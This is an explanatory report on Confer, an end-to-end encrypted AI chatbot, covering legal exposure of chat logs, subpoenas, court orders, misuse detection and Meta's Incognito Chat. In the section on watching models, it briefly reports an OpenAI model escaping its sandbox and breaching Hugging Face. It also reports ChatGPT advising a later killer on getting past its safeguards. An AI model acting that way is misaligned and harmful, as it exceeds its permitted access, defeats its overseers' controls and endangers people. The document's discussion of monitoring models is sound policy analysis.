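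If that happened, anyone who had recorded Ana's Noise sessions could work out the temporary keys and read the sessions. Forward secrecy wouldn't help, because the eavesdropper would calculate the deleted secret from the numbers both sides had sent openly. They could also forge the signatures on quotes, but this would affect only later conversations, since a forged quote can't change one that is already over.

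Ana's stored chats are in less danger. Their keys are derived from a 32-byte secret with a hash function, without public-key cryptography. The best known quantum method would reduce the work of guessing such a key from about 2²⁵⁶ steps to about 2¹²⁸, which is still far too many to carry out. A breakthrough against hash functions or ordinary ciphers would be a separate discovery from one against public-key cryptography.

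Cryptographers have prepared for quantum computers by designing replacement algorithms that use different mathematical problems. Cowen had heard that large companies could take five years to switch. Marlinspike replied that the industry has now been through such a change once and would probably be faster next time. Signal added quantum-resistant keys in 2023, after Marlinspike stepped down as its chief executive.

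Confer's README doesn't mention quantum-resistant encryption, and the standard version of Noise doesn't include it, though Confer may have added it without documenting it there. Major browsers already use quantum-resistant keys for web connections when the server supports them, which may protect Ana's traffic from someone recording it on the network. It wouldn't protect her from a company that handles the web connection at Confer's end, because that company decrypts the browser's layer and sees the Noise messages inside.

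AI might also break the replacements, some of which people have studied for less time than the methods they replace. Signal therefore combines old and new methods, so that an attacker has to break both. Confer could do the same in its handshake, which would make later sessions safer but wouldn't protect any that someone has already recorded.

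## What others can still obtain about a user

People usually get hold of someone's AI chats without attacking a processor. With an ordinary chatbot, an employee can open the chats, a thief can copy the database, and a court can order the company to produce them. Confer's design prevents anyone from getting the text of Ana's chats in these ways, as long as the TEE and its software work as intended. It doesn't hide her email address or when she uses the service, and a court can still ask Ana herself for the chats.

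### Training, staff review, advertising and breaches

OpenAI trains its models on conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user turns this off, but excludes business accounts by default. Anthropic adopted similar terms for Claude's personal accounts in 2025. It keeps chats for up to five years if the user allows training and for 30 days otherwise, so allowing training also leaves chats exposed to theft and court orders for longer.

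To train on Ana's chats, Confer would have to add server software that copies them out of the TEE to its public log.

Google has human reviewers read some Gemini chats. It keeps the reviewed chats for up to three years, separately from the user's account, so deleting a chat doesn't delete the reviewers' copy. Providers also send reviewers chats that their software has flagged as possible misuse. Constantin reports that Marlinspike describes this practice as scoring everything users do for "badness". Confer's employees can't open a stored chat, even at the customer's request. A user who needed help with a strange answer would have to paste the text into an email, which Confer could read and keep.

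By early 2026 OpenAI was testing advertising, according to *Moxie Marlinspike has a privacy-conscious alternative to ChatGPT*. OpenAI promised that advertisers wouldn't see conversations, but its own software uses the conversation to choose the ad. Meta has used people's chats with Meta AI to personalise ads in most countries since December 2025. Advertisers can learn about users this way without receiving any text. If a lender pays to reach people who ask a chatbot about debt, it learns something about the finances of everyone who clicks on the ad.

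Confer makes its money from subscriptions. Encryption alone wouldn't rule out advertising, because a program inside the TEE could read a chat and pick an ad without showing the text to Confer's staff. A click on the ad would still reveal the chat's topic. But Confer would have to include that program in its published image, where outsiders could find it.

Ordinary providers have already exposed users' chats. In January 2025, security researchers found that a database at the Chinese chatbot company DeepSeek was open to anyone on the internet, with users' chats in readable form. In March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of strangers' conversations. A thief who copied Confer's database would get ciphertext and probably email addresses. The thief could use any addresses to send Confer's customers fake sign-in emails, which would be most dangerous for people who use a recovery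 code instead of a passkey.

### The fight over ChatGPT's logs

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, claiming that the company had trained on its articles without permission and that ChatGPT could reproduce them. To prove the second claim, the newspaper wanted to see what ChatGPT had written to real users. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered chats that users had deleted and, as Goodin notes, sensitive ones that businesses had sent through OpenAI's programming interface (API). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that such rulings meant even psychotherapy sessions on ChatGPT might not stay private.

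The order didn't apply to large business and education customers, or to API customers whose contracts already stopped OpenAI from storing their data. OpenAI objected and lost in June. In October, Wang approved an agreement between the two sides that ended OpenAI's duty to save new chats as of 26 September 2025. OpenAI could go back to deleting chats after 30 days, but it had to keep what it had already saved under the order.

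By then the two sides were arguing over how many chats the newspapers could read. The newspapers had asked for 120 million. OpenAI had offered a sample of 20 million, but later wanted to search the sample and hand over only the relevant conversations. In November 2025, Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025) reports that she found OpenAI had failed to explain how this endangered its users' privacy, since the chats would be anonymised and a protective order would limit their use.

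Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reported that the chats came from a random sample covering December 2022 to November 2024, which left out business, education and API customers. All of them therefore date from before the preservation order. People who typed something personal into ChatGPT in 2023 had no reason to expect that a newspaper's lawyers would be able to read it.

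In a letter to the court quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI objected that it knew of no other court that had ordered a company to produce personal information wholesale on this scale. It pointed out that people who sue Google can't search the private emails of millions of Gmail users. The comparison is fair as far as users' privacy goes, since most of the 20 million chats had nothing to do with newspapers. But the lawsuit is about what ChatGPT wrote, and ChatGPT wrote half of every conversation in the sample, whereas Google doesn't write its users' emails.

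Wang stood by her decision in December. The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats* reports that she thought the logs would help show whether OpenAI had infringed copyright and would test its claim that the Times had manipulated evidence. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders on 5 January 2026, including her refusal to let OpenAI run a search first.

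The newspapers then also demanded that OpenAI retrieve what could be millions of deleted chats, according to Belanger (2026), in *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs*. In March, Wang ordered the company to produce 88 million output logs from before it introduced a filter against reproducing books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). In July the newspapers asked for sanctions, accusing OpenAI of deleting chat logs and of hiding for two years that it had tools to search them, Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports. OpenAI denied this and said it was protecting its users, according to 24matins' *La guerre du copyright entre la presse américain et OpenAI* (2026). In early November the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on whether the case could be decided without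 a trial, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

The harm to any one ChatGPT user is probably small, because OpenAI removed identifying details and the lawyers are looking for copied articles. But removing a name doesn't always hide a person, especially if they have described their job, town and illness in the same chat. The case also shows that a court can override a company's promise to delete chats.

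A similar preservation order against Confer would make it keep ciphertext that it can't read, but Ana could still decrypt the saved copies with her passkey. Even if she had deleted a chat long before a lawsuit began, the order could preserve it until another court told her to decrypt it.

### Are chats with an AI privileged?

Attorney-client privilege usually keeps what people tell their lawyers in confidence out of court. A separate rule protects work product, the material that people or their lawyers prepare for a lawsuit. In February 2026, two American judges considered how these protections apply to AI chats and reached different results.

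In *United States v. Heppner*, a businessman facing fraud charges had used Claude to work on his defence and shared the results with his lawyers. FBI agents seized about 31 of these documents when they searched his home. Judge Jed Rakoff in New York ruled that neither attorney-client privilege nor the work-product doctrine protected them, because Claude isn't a lawyer and Heppner's lawyers hadn't told him to use it. Rakoff also thought Heppner couldn't expect confidentiality, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to train on chats and disclose them to third parties, including the government.

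In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, an employment case in Michigan, a magistrate judge protected the AI materials of a plaintiff who had no lawyer from disclosure. The judge treated ChatGPT as a tool and reasoned that using it doesn't amount to showing your work to your opponent.

The outcomes differ partly because Warner was preparing her own case, while Heppner had lawyers and acted without their direction. Neither ruling binds other courts. A Confer user could answer Rakoff's point about the privacy policy by arguing that the company can't read or disclose the text. But Confer isn't a lawyer either, so Heppner would probably have lost his claim to attorney-client privilege even if he had used it. Anyone who wants privilege would do better to talk to a lawyer first, even if their chatbot is encrypted.

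### What Confer knows about its users

Confer users can be tied to their real-world identity through the account they sign in with. An early user in the Privacy Guides thread *Confer* could sign in only with a Google account. Confer then added registration by email, and Johannsen found both options in January 2026. An email address often contains the owner's name, and Google usually knows much more than that. Earlier that month, Goodin wrote that Confer, like Signal, offers no way to tie users to their real-world identity through their email address, network address or other details, which was wrong then and is still wrong. Even Signal requires a phone number.

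Another participant in the thread asked why Confer needed an email address, since a passkey can identify a returning user without one. Somebody suggested that requiring an email prevents abuse of the free plan, which seems likely because people could otherwise create a new account every time they ran out of messages.

The privacy label on Confer's App Store page lists only contact information and identifiers as data linked to the user, not chats, purchases, location or records of how people use the app. Apple counts data as collected only if the developer or its partners can access it for longer than it takes to answer a request, which would explain why encrypted chats aren't listed. But developers fill in these labels themselves, and this one covers the iPhone app, not the website. Confer must also have more information about users than the label lists, since it needs to know which accounts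 have paid and count each free user's messages to enforce the daily limit.

Confer could therefore hand over:

- the email address or Google account that a person signs in with
- the public half of the passkey, which can't decrypt anything
- subscription dates and any payment records it keeps (for purchases in the app, Apple handles the card)
- encrypted chats, memories and attachments, along with their sizes and the times when they reached the server
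- any network addresses and connection times it has logged

The last item is the hardest to assess. Every server receives a user's network address so that it can reply, but it doesn't have to record the address. The developer in the other Privacy Guides thread titled *Confer* found no published code for accounts and billing, so outsiders can't check what that system records. Apple's Private Cloud Compute reduces this problem by sending requests through an independent relay, so Apple's servers never receive the user's network address. Confer could do the same for live messages, but it would still have to link each stored chat to an account.

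The size and timing of encrypted messages can also reveal their subject. In November 2025 Microsoft researchers showed that someone watching encrypted traffic could often tell whether a chatbot conversation was about a particular topic. Chatbots send their replies a few words at a time, which leaves a recognisable pattern of packet sizes and delays. Several providers responded by adding random padding. The Noise protocol allows padding but doesn't add it automatically, so Confer's users have this protection only if the app and proxy add it.

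In 2016 a federal grand jury in Virginia subpoenaed the organisation behind Signal, Marlinspike's earlier messaging app. All it could provide about a user was when the account was created and when it last connected. Confer can't keep so little data while it stores chats, sells subscriptions and signs people in by email. It could at least make accounts easy to delete. Since 2022 Apple has required apps that offer account creation to offer account deletion too, so Confer's iPhone app should have the option.

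### The same subpoena at an ordinary provider and at Confer

Under the Stored Communications Act, a US law from 1986, investigators can subpoena a customer's name, connection times, network addresses and means of payment, but they generally need a warrant for the text of conversations. The Act also bars email companies and similar services from giving the text to private litigants. Courts haven't settled whether a chatbot counts as one of these services. The newspapers avoided most of this problem because they were suing OpenAI itself and could demand evidence from it as their opponent. Goodin writes that platforms must turn over user data to police or private litigants who have a valid subpoena, which is too simple for the text of conversations.

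Suppose Ana does leave her job and joins a competitor. Her old employer accuses her of stealing its customer list, and a prosecutor opens an investigation. Ana used both an ordinary chatbot and Confer in March, so the prosecutor serves both companies with the same subpoena and a warrant for the chats.

| What the prosecutor asks for | Ordinary provider | Confer |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's identity | Name, email address and perhaps phone number | Email address or Google account |
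| Payments | Billing records | Billing records, or a record of a purchase through Apple |
| Connections | Logged times and network addresses | Whatever times and addresses it has logged |
| Chats from March | Full text | Ciphertext, with sizes and dates |
| Attached files | Readable files | Ciphertext, with sizes and dates |
| Memory | Readable notes about Ana | Ciphertext |
| Chats Ana deleted in January | Nothing, unless it kept copies | Nothing, unless it kept the ciphertext |

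If Ana asked whether she could take the list with her, the prosecutor can read her question and the answer in the ordinary provider's reply, which may settle the case. Confer's reply contains nothing like that, but it could still help the prosecutor. If the stolen list is a file of 4,218,624 bytes, Confer's records might show that Ana uploaded an attachment of 4,218,652 bytes at 11:40 on the night before she resigned. A common way of encrypting files adds 28 bytes, which is the difference between the two sizes. Unless Confer pads attachments to hide their size, the prosecutor would have good evidence that Ana uploaded the list, even without decrypting the attachment.

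The prosecutor could also learn from Confer's records where to look next. If the email address belongs to Google, a second warrant could get Ana's emails. If the network address belongs to a hotel, the prosecutor knows where she was.

### An order to change the software

If a court orders Confer to hand over the data it has, Confer can comply and still keep its promise, because it has only ciphertext. A prosecutor who wanted Ana's next conversation could instead ask a court to make Confer change its software, and Confer's promise would then depend on whether the court agreed.

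Courts have made companies record information they had chosen not to record. In 2007 a federal court in California ordered TorrentSpy, a search site for shared files, to log user information that its servers had held only briefly in memory. The court decided that information held in memory counted as stored information under TorrentSpy's control. In 2021 a Swiss order made Proton, the company behind Lumo, log the network address of a French climate activist who used its email service. Proton couldn't read the account's encrypted emails, but the address helped the police identify the activist.

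Like TorrentSpy's data, Ana's plaintext exists briefly in a server's memory. TorrentSpy could read its own server's memory, whereas Confer says it can't read inside the TEE. Confer could argue that it therefore doesn't control the plaintext in any useful sense, but a court might reply that Confer controls it by writing the software that handles it.

The best-known American dispute over whether the government can force a company to weaken its own product ended without an appeals court ruling. In 2016 a judge ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock the iPhone of a man who had carried out a mass shooting in San Bernardino. The order relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets courts issue orders to make their other decisions effective. Apple fought the order, but the FBI found another way into the phone and dropped the case. In a similar case in New York that year,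 a different judge sided with Apple.

Other countries give their governments clearer powers. Britain can issue secret notices that require companies to maintain the ability to provide data. After receiving one, Apple stopped offering its strongest cloud encryption to new British users in February 2025. A company can also shut down, as the email provider Lavabit did in 2013 after a court ordered it to hand over its encryption keys.

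If a court made Confer alter the server software to copy Ana's messages, Confer would have to add the altered release to its public log. Outsiders could discover the change by reading the source code or rebuilding the release, but they wouldn't see the court order, the target or the reason for the change. A mismatch between their rebuild and the logged release could also come from an innocent mistake.

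Courts often forbid companies to tell anyone about an order, and it is unclear how that would apply to a log that works only if it is public. A judge might decide that adding the release to the log would reveal too much. The prosecutor could then ask for a change that the log doesn't record, such as sending Ana's browser an altered page or starting to save her network address in Confer's account system. The log therefore gives Ana some protection against an order to change the server, but very little against an order aimed at her browser or metadata.

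### Getting the chats from Ana

The prosecutor may be able to get Ana's chats without Confer. If the police seize her laptop while Confer is open, they can read her chats on the screen. If the laptop is locked, they need her fingerprint or PIN, and American courts disagree about whether the police can make her provide it. The Fifth Amendment protects people from having to testify against themselves. In 2024 a federal appeals court on the West Coast ruled that pressing a suspect's thumb to a phone didn't count as testimony. In January 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled that making a suspect unlock a phone with his thumb was testimony. State courts also disagree about passcodes.

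Ana's position is weaker in a civil lawsuit. Her old employer could sue her and ask for every relevant document under her control, including chats she can decrypt with her passkey. If she refused, the judge could fine her or tell the jury to assume the chats would have helped the employer. Deleting the passkey once she expected a lawsuit could count as destroying evidence.

Even so, who receives the demand affects how soon Ana learns of it. An ordinary provider can give her chats to the police under an order that forbids it to tell her, and she may not find out for months. If Confer can't decrypt them, the police have to get them from Ana or her devices, and she will usually know in time to call a lawyer.

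## Preventing misuse when the operator cannot read chats

The encryption that keeps a prosecutor out of Ana's chats would also protect someone who used Confer to run a propaganda campaign or plan a murder. The largest chatbot companies search their users' conversations for such people, but Confer designed its service so that it can't.

### What OpenAI found in its users' chats

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that the company banned for running covert influence campaigns. A Russian group controlled a fake research organisation in Latin America, the Social Research Center, and mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Antoniuk reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) that the centre's local staff apparently did not know who they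 were working for. An Iranian group placed almost 100 articles under the names of invented journalists.

The Russians mostly used ChatGPT for office work. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), they used it to write reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI didn't see them producing campaign material with it. Huo notes in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) that the reports revealed details of campaigns nobody had previously linked to Russia. No model could sensibly refuse to write a progress report. OpenAI could work out what the accounts were for because it could read their chats, and it passed what it learned to the authorities. Confer could not have read the same reports, because it would have held them as ciphertext.

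It is harder to tell how much the bans achieved. The Russians had people doing research for them and could have written their own reports, so losing ChatGPT may have only inconvenienced them. Exposure probably hurt them more. In August, OpenAI had banned another Russian group after some AI-generated social media posts led its investigators to a fake expert institute. That campaign seems to have reached relatively small audiences, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026).

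Six days after the October report, eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI over harm to its users, following a similar suit by Florida in June. Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) lists their allegations, including that ChatGPT encouraged delusions and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for younger users. A company that reads chats could notice that a teenager had written about suicide every night for a week and try to get help, but nobody at Confer would know if a teenager did the same there.

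Most of the states' allegations are about what ChatGPT wrote, though, and a company can improve that by training the model better. In the Russian case, most of the replies were harmless in themselves, and the danger came from what the users meant to do. Reading chats matters much more for that kind of misuse, because a model can't detect someone's purpose from a single innocent request.

### From an automated flag to the police

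In June 2025, OpenAI closed the ChatGPT account of someone who went on to kill eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. In a letter to the Canadian government that month, O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained how the company had handled the account. The process has four steps, and other large providers do much the same:

1. Software looks for signs that someone is breaking the company's rules.
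2. A person reviews the accounts that the software flags.
3. The company closes an account if its user has broken the rules.
4. If the messages suggest a serious enough threat, the company tells the police.

BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* reports that OpenAI banned the killer for using its models "in furtherance of violent activities". OpenAI didn't tell the police, because its reviewers hadn't found "credible and imminent planning".

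Someone at OpenAI had therefore looked at the killer's account eight months before the attack, and reporting it then might have saved eight lives. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria for reporting accounts more flexible, because someone planning violence may not mention a target, a method or a date to a chatbot. Under the new criteria, it would report the same account. Confer can't read its users' chats, so it couldn't have reported such an account under any criteria.

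Confer also couldn't reconsider old cases. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said OpenAI would review accounts it had already flagged and report any that met the new standard. OpenAI didn't specifically confirm this, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*. But OpenAI could do such a review if it still had the chats.

However, OpenAI had all the access it needed, and the attack still happened. The killer had opened a second account, which OpenAI's system for catching banned users missed until the killer's name became public. Nobody knows what the police would have done with a report in June 2025. O'Leary's letter gives no example of a report to the police preventing an attack. Such examples would be hard to publish, since police keep investigations confidential and can rarely be sure that a person they stopped would have attacked. Reporting may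 still prevent attacks, but the public can't verify much of that benefit.

The model may also have been at fault. In September 2026, Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had vividly described violence to the killer and advised the killer on getting past its safeguards, according to The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026). The magazine didn't describe its sources. If its account is right, a model that did neither would have made those conversations less dangerous without anyone reading them.

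### How many innocent people would the police hear about?

Very few people who write about violence are going to commit it, so a company that reports more of them will mostly report people who are harmless. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users and 50 of them are planning a killing. The software flags 90% of the planners, and wrongly flags one in every 10,000 of the other users:

50 × 0.9 = 45 planners flagged

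500,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 50,000 other people flagged

Only about one flagged person in 1,100 would be a real threat. If human reviewers then cleared 99% of the harmless people and missed none of the planners, the company would report 545 people to the police, 500 of them harmless. These figures are invented, and the real ones could be better or much worse. Many people would accept 500 needless police visits to find 45 people planning to kill, but the company would also have had reviewers look through the private conversations of 50,000 harmless people and software score everyone else's.

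In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, the Canadian law professor Geist (2026) opposes lowering the threshold for similar reasons. He sees a big difference between regulating what chatbots write and requiring companies to monitor what their users write. He worries that innocent users could face police investigations, and that the same duty would spread to email, text messages and files stored online. He would require companies to publish their standards for contacting the police and how often they do so each year.

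CIPPIC, a technology law clinic at the University of Ottawa, is more concerned about the lack of rules. It points out that restricting who can use chatbots wouldn't settle what a company must do when its systems detect alarming behaviour. A public standard like the one Geist wants would partly settle this, even if it were no stricter than OpenAI's current one. Neither proposal does much about a company that can't detect the behaviour.

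### Should companies watch the models instead?

Marlinspike objects to the first step, in which software scores everybody. Constantin reports that Marlinspike, in his interview with Cowen, called the result "larger and more efficient than any other mass surveillance machinery in history". The claim about size is hard to check because intelligence agencies don't publish the size of their systems. The claim about efficiency is persuasive. A wiretap records what people say to each other, and someone then has to listen to it. Chatbot users type out their private thoughts for a company whose software can read all of them at once. The company could also make the same software look for political opinions by changing its instructions.

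Marlinspike would accept some crime to avoid this. The introduction to his Conversations with Tyler interview mentions his view that law enforcement should stay deliberately imperfect. That is at least a candid position, because it allows for the drawbacks of private chatbots.

His comparison of a chatbot to a therapist partly supports the other side. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's highest court held that a therapist must take reasonable care to protect someone whom a patient seriously threatens. Confer therefore promises more secrecy than many therapists can. The comparison still gives his argument some support, because a therapist makes a judgement about one patient they know and doesn't monitor the whole country. People troubled by violent thoughts may also be less willing to discuss them with a person or a chatbot if they expect the police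 to visit. It is unknown how many people this deters or how many attacks reporting prevents.

Marlinspike's alternative is to look for bad tendencies in the models. AI companies would train narrow models that each detect one kind of behaviour, such as encouraging self-harm, and use them to check the general models that people talk to. A company could do much of this before releasing a model, without reading any users' chats, by running the model through thousands of made-up conversations and having the narrow models mark its replies.

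Cowen asked whether using AI to watch AI really counts, citing a recent incident in which an OpenAI model broke out of its sandbox, a closed test environment, and breached Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Marlinspike said it does count. The incident partly supports him, since scoring users for bad behaviour doesn't protect against a model that causes trouble on its own. But it also suggests that AI companies don't fully control what they build, and a narrow model could miss the same warning signs as the people who trained it. Because a narrow model can only label text, it couldn't break into anything, but it would still make mistakes.

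Those mistakes would at least do less damage than mistakes about people. Suppose 20 narrow models check every reply, and each wrongly objects to one harmless reply in 1,000. If their errors are independent, the share of harmless replies that at least one of them objects to is

1 − 0.999²⁰ ≈ 2%

That would annoy users, but a wrongly blocked reply is much easier to put right than a wrongful police investigation.

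Marlinspike's proposal works best against harm that comes from the model's behaviour, which includes most of what the attorneys general allege. It would have done little about the Social Research Center, because the ChatGPT replies that a narrow model would have checked were competent office reports. Anyone who replaces chat reading with his proposal has to accept that some operations like that one will stay hidden.

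### Safeguards that need no human reader

Confer already has one safeguard of this kind. The developers of most open-weight models train them to refuse some requests and to answer people in distress with care, and the models keep that training when they run in a TEE. Confer's users can't alter the model on its server, whereas someone who runs a model on their own computer controls it completely, so Confer gives a skilled and determined criminal less freedom than they could already have at home. It may give more freedom to a criminal who lacks the skill or money to run a capable model at home, because they can now use one in private for $35 a month or less.

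Confer could add a small model inside the TEE that checks each message and reply. The conversation would stay inside the TEE if the model only blocked the reply or displayed a helpline number. But if it alerted Confer's staff, Confer would have built the kind of scoring system that Marlinspike objects to.

In their article for Tech Policy Press, Mallory Knodel and Andrés Fábrega set two conditions for using AI on end-to-end encrypted messages. No third party may see or use the content without breaking the encryption, and the content may be used only to fulfill the user's own requests. A misuse check that alerts Confer's staff would fail both conditions. A check that only blocks replies would meet the first, but it's debatable whether it would meet the second, since the user never asked for it. If Confer put the check in its published image, outsiders could see which kind it was, but they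 could also study it for weaknesses more easily than they could study a secret system at OpenAI.

Nothing in Confer's published design suggests that it runs such a check, and the README in openinertia's copy of the image repository lists no separate safety model. Users therefore seem to depend on Confer's chosen models to refuse harmful requests. Because Confer didn't name those models at launch, outsiders couldn't look up their safety test results.

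Signal can't read its users' messages either, but a person who receives a threat on Signal can take it to the police. A chatbot conversation has no human recipient who could do this. A user could tell Confer about a dangerous reply, but someone who is planning a murder won't report their own chat.

Confer can also act on account information. It could notice 200 new accounts in an hour, or close an account after a tip from the police. But it couldn't tell from the account records whether the new users worked for a propaganda office or were students in the same lecture. It can forbid misuse in its terms of service but can't search chats for violations.

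This also makes it harder to learn from a disaster. If the Tumbler Ridge killer had used Confer, investigators would have had to unlock the killer's chats to find out what the model wrote. Without those chats, Confer wouldn't know whether its model had behaved badly or how to correct it.

### Could Confer comply with laws on dangerous chats?

In June 2026, Canada's government proposed rules for large chatbots in *Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026). The bill would create a regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, which would issue guidelines on when companies should notify the national police, the RCMP. The guidelines would cover content that gives reasonable grounds to suspect a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. That is a lower bar than the "credible and imminent planning" OpenAI looked for in 2025, but a company that never sees its users' messages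 would still rarely have such grounds.

The bill doesn't require companies to search for harmful content. Later regulations could make them use technology to block uploads of child sexual abuse material. Confer would have to run that technology on the user's device or inside the TEE. The bill exempts private messages on social media from its duties, but not chatbot conversations. The duties would apply to chatbots whose number of users exceeds a threshold the government has yet to set, and to smaller ones it names because they pose a significant risk. Confer may be too small for the duties to apply.

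If the bill did apply to Confer, Confer could probably meet most of the duties without reading chats:

| Duty in Bill C-34 | How Confer could meet it |
|---|---|
| Reduce the risk that the chatbot produces harmful content or encourages violence or self-harm | Choose models carefully and run checks inside the TEE |
| Interrupt the chat if a user expresses an intention to harm themselves or seriously injure someone, and direct them to a crisis service with human staff | Have software inside the TEE do it automatically |
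| Let users flag harmful replies | Let users choose which replies to send to Confer |
| Assess how well its measures work | Test them on made-up conversations, which may differ from real ones |
| Tell the regulator how often it notified the police about a threat | Report the number, which would probably be close to zero |

The bill may still change. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reported on 5 December that the committee studying the bill had one day of public testimony left and would turn to amendments in the new year. The government has a majority, so it can decide which amendments pass. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province had wanted (The Canadian Press, *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says*, 2026). After the Mother Jones article,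 Prime Minister Mark Carney said Parliament would address AI safety in the autumn, but it wasn't clear whether he meant this bill or a separate one (Karadeglija, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, 2026).

California's SB 243, passed in 2025, requires chatbot platforms to have procedures for detecting and responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, according to a California State Assembly analysis (2026). Software could largely satisfy this law.

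Another California bill would be much harder for Confer to comply with. According to a California State Assembly committee, the bill would require a chatbot to show a warning and a crisis line the first time a user credibly expressed an intention to harm themselves or someone else. If the user did so again within 72 hours, the chatbot would have to stop replying until a human moderator had reviewed the message in context. Confer has no moderator who could read the message, so unless it gave its staff access to the TEE, a user in crisis would have to either show the conversation to a stranger or stop getting replies.

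## Bringing Confer's technology to Meta AI

Confer may be too small for laws like these to cover, but Meta AI is not. In March 2026, Marlinspike announced that he would help Meta build Confer's privacy technology into Meta AI. If he succeeds, far more people will have a chatbot whose operator can't read their conversations, and Meta will face the same problem with misuse as Confer.

### The March 2026 agreement

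Marlinspike compared the project to his work on encrypting WhatsApp. In a post on Confer's blog, which Muffett quotes, he promised to "do the same thing again, for AI chat." He said Confer would stay independent and that he would work on both Confer and the Meta project.

Besides reaching more people, Marlinspike wanted better models. Confer depends on open-weight models, while Meta was developing its own advanced ones. He wrote that the project would combine the most private chat technology with the most capable models in the world, which was generous to Meta. According to *Life After Llama*, Muse Spark, the first model from Meta's new AI division, led some tests on health and on images but fell short in coding and in carrying out tasks. Meta kept its weights closed at first but published an open-weight version in October 2026. Confer could in principle run that version without any agreement,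 so reaching more people is now the better reason for the project.

Confer's technology goes to Meta, but in the quoted passage Marlinspike doesn't promise Confer's subscribers access to Meta's models in return. He also doesn't give a date, name a first product or mention payment. He leaves open whether Meta will adopt Confer's reproducible builds and whether private chats will be the default. The default mattered a great deal on WhatsApp, where most users had never sought out encryption.

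### How Incognito Chat works

On 13 May 2026 Meta announced Incognito Chat, a private way to talk to Meta AI in WhatsApp. Meta promised a space to think "without anyone watching", according to Reuters' *Meta to launch 'Incognito Chat' for private AI conversations on WhatsApp* (2026). Some users of the latest Android and iPhone versions got it first, according to WABetaInfo's *Mark Zuckerberg announces Incognito Chat with Meta AI on WhatsApp*. Meta planned to extend it to more WhatsApp users and to the Meta AI app over the following months.

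Suppose Ana had asked Incognito Chat, rather than Confer, whether to leave her job. Help Net Security's *WhatsApp adds Incognito Chat for private Meta AI conversations* explains that messages there disappear by default and that Meta doesn't store the conversations on its servers. Ana couldn't continue the chat on her laptop that evening, but she also couldn't lock herself out of it by deleting a passkey. A prosecutor who went to Meta a month later would find no chat to demand, not even an encrypted one. ChatAI's *WhatsApp’s New Incognito Chat Lets Users Talk to AI Privately* (2026) reports that WhatsApp can see when someone opens an Incognito Chat, so Meta would still know that Ana had used the feature.

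The feature runs on Private Processing, a system Meta introduced in April 2025 and also uses for WhatsApp's message summaries. According to *Meta AI’s Incognito Chat*, it uses the same combination of AMD confidential VMs and NVIDIA GPUs. Meta's *Private Processing Technical Whitepaper* lists Meta and WhatsApp among the unauthorised parties that must not see data inside the TEE.

The security firm NCC Group reviewed the system in 2025, and NCC Group's *WhatsApp Message Summarization Report* (2025) lists its main parts. Together they work roughly like this:

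1. The phone encrypts its request and sends it through a relay, using a method called Oblivious HTTP. The relay learns the phone's network address but can't read the request, and Meta receives the request without the address.
2. The phone and the TEE set up a second encrypted connection using RA-TLS, a form of ordinary web encryption in which the server also presents its quote.
3. The phone checks that the software in the quote appears in a public record.
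4. The phone sends the message, the model answers inside the TEE, and the reply comes back encrypted.

The second step does the same job as Confer's Noise handshake. WhatsApp can build the quote into web encryption because it is an installed app rather than a web page. The relay in the first step hides the user's IP address from Meta, whereas Confer's servers receive every user's IP address unless Confer has added a relay without documenting it. The relay only hides the address if its owner and Meta don't compare records.

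NCC Group spent 115 person-days on its review, which also covered public proofs of the prompts that Meta's own software gives the model. A company could keep every conversation inside a TEE and still instruct the model to recommend an advertiser's products, but publishing the prompts would reveal such an instruction. However, NCC Group was reviewing message summaries, and it finished almost a year before Meta announced Incognito Chat. Neither its report nor the Trail of Bits audit of the summaries covers the software that Meta has added since.

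### Does Incognito Chat contain Confer's technology?

In describing Incognito Chat, Meta credits Private Processing and doesn't mention Confer, so any link between Incognito Chat and Confer is undocumented. The dates also suggest that Confer contributed little. Meta had introduced Private Processing 11 months before Marlinspike announced the agreement, and it launched Incognito Chat two months after the announcement. Two months was enough time for him to give advice or review the design, but hardly enough to replace the foundations of a system intended for WhatsApp's users.

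People could easily assume that Marlinspike worked on Incognito Chat, since he promised private AI chat at Meta in March and Meta released it in May. His reputation may therefore have given it some credibility, even though he didn't work on it. Either he or Meta could clear this up with a brief statement.

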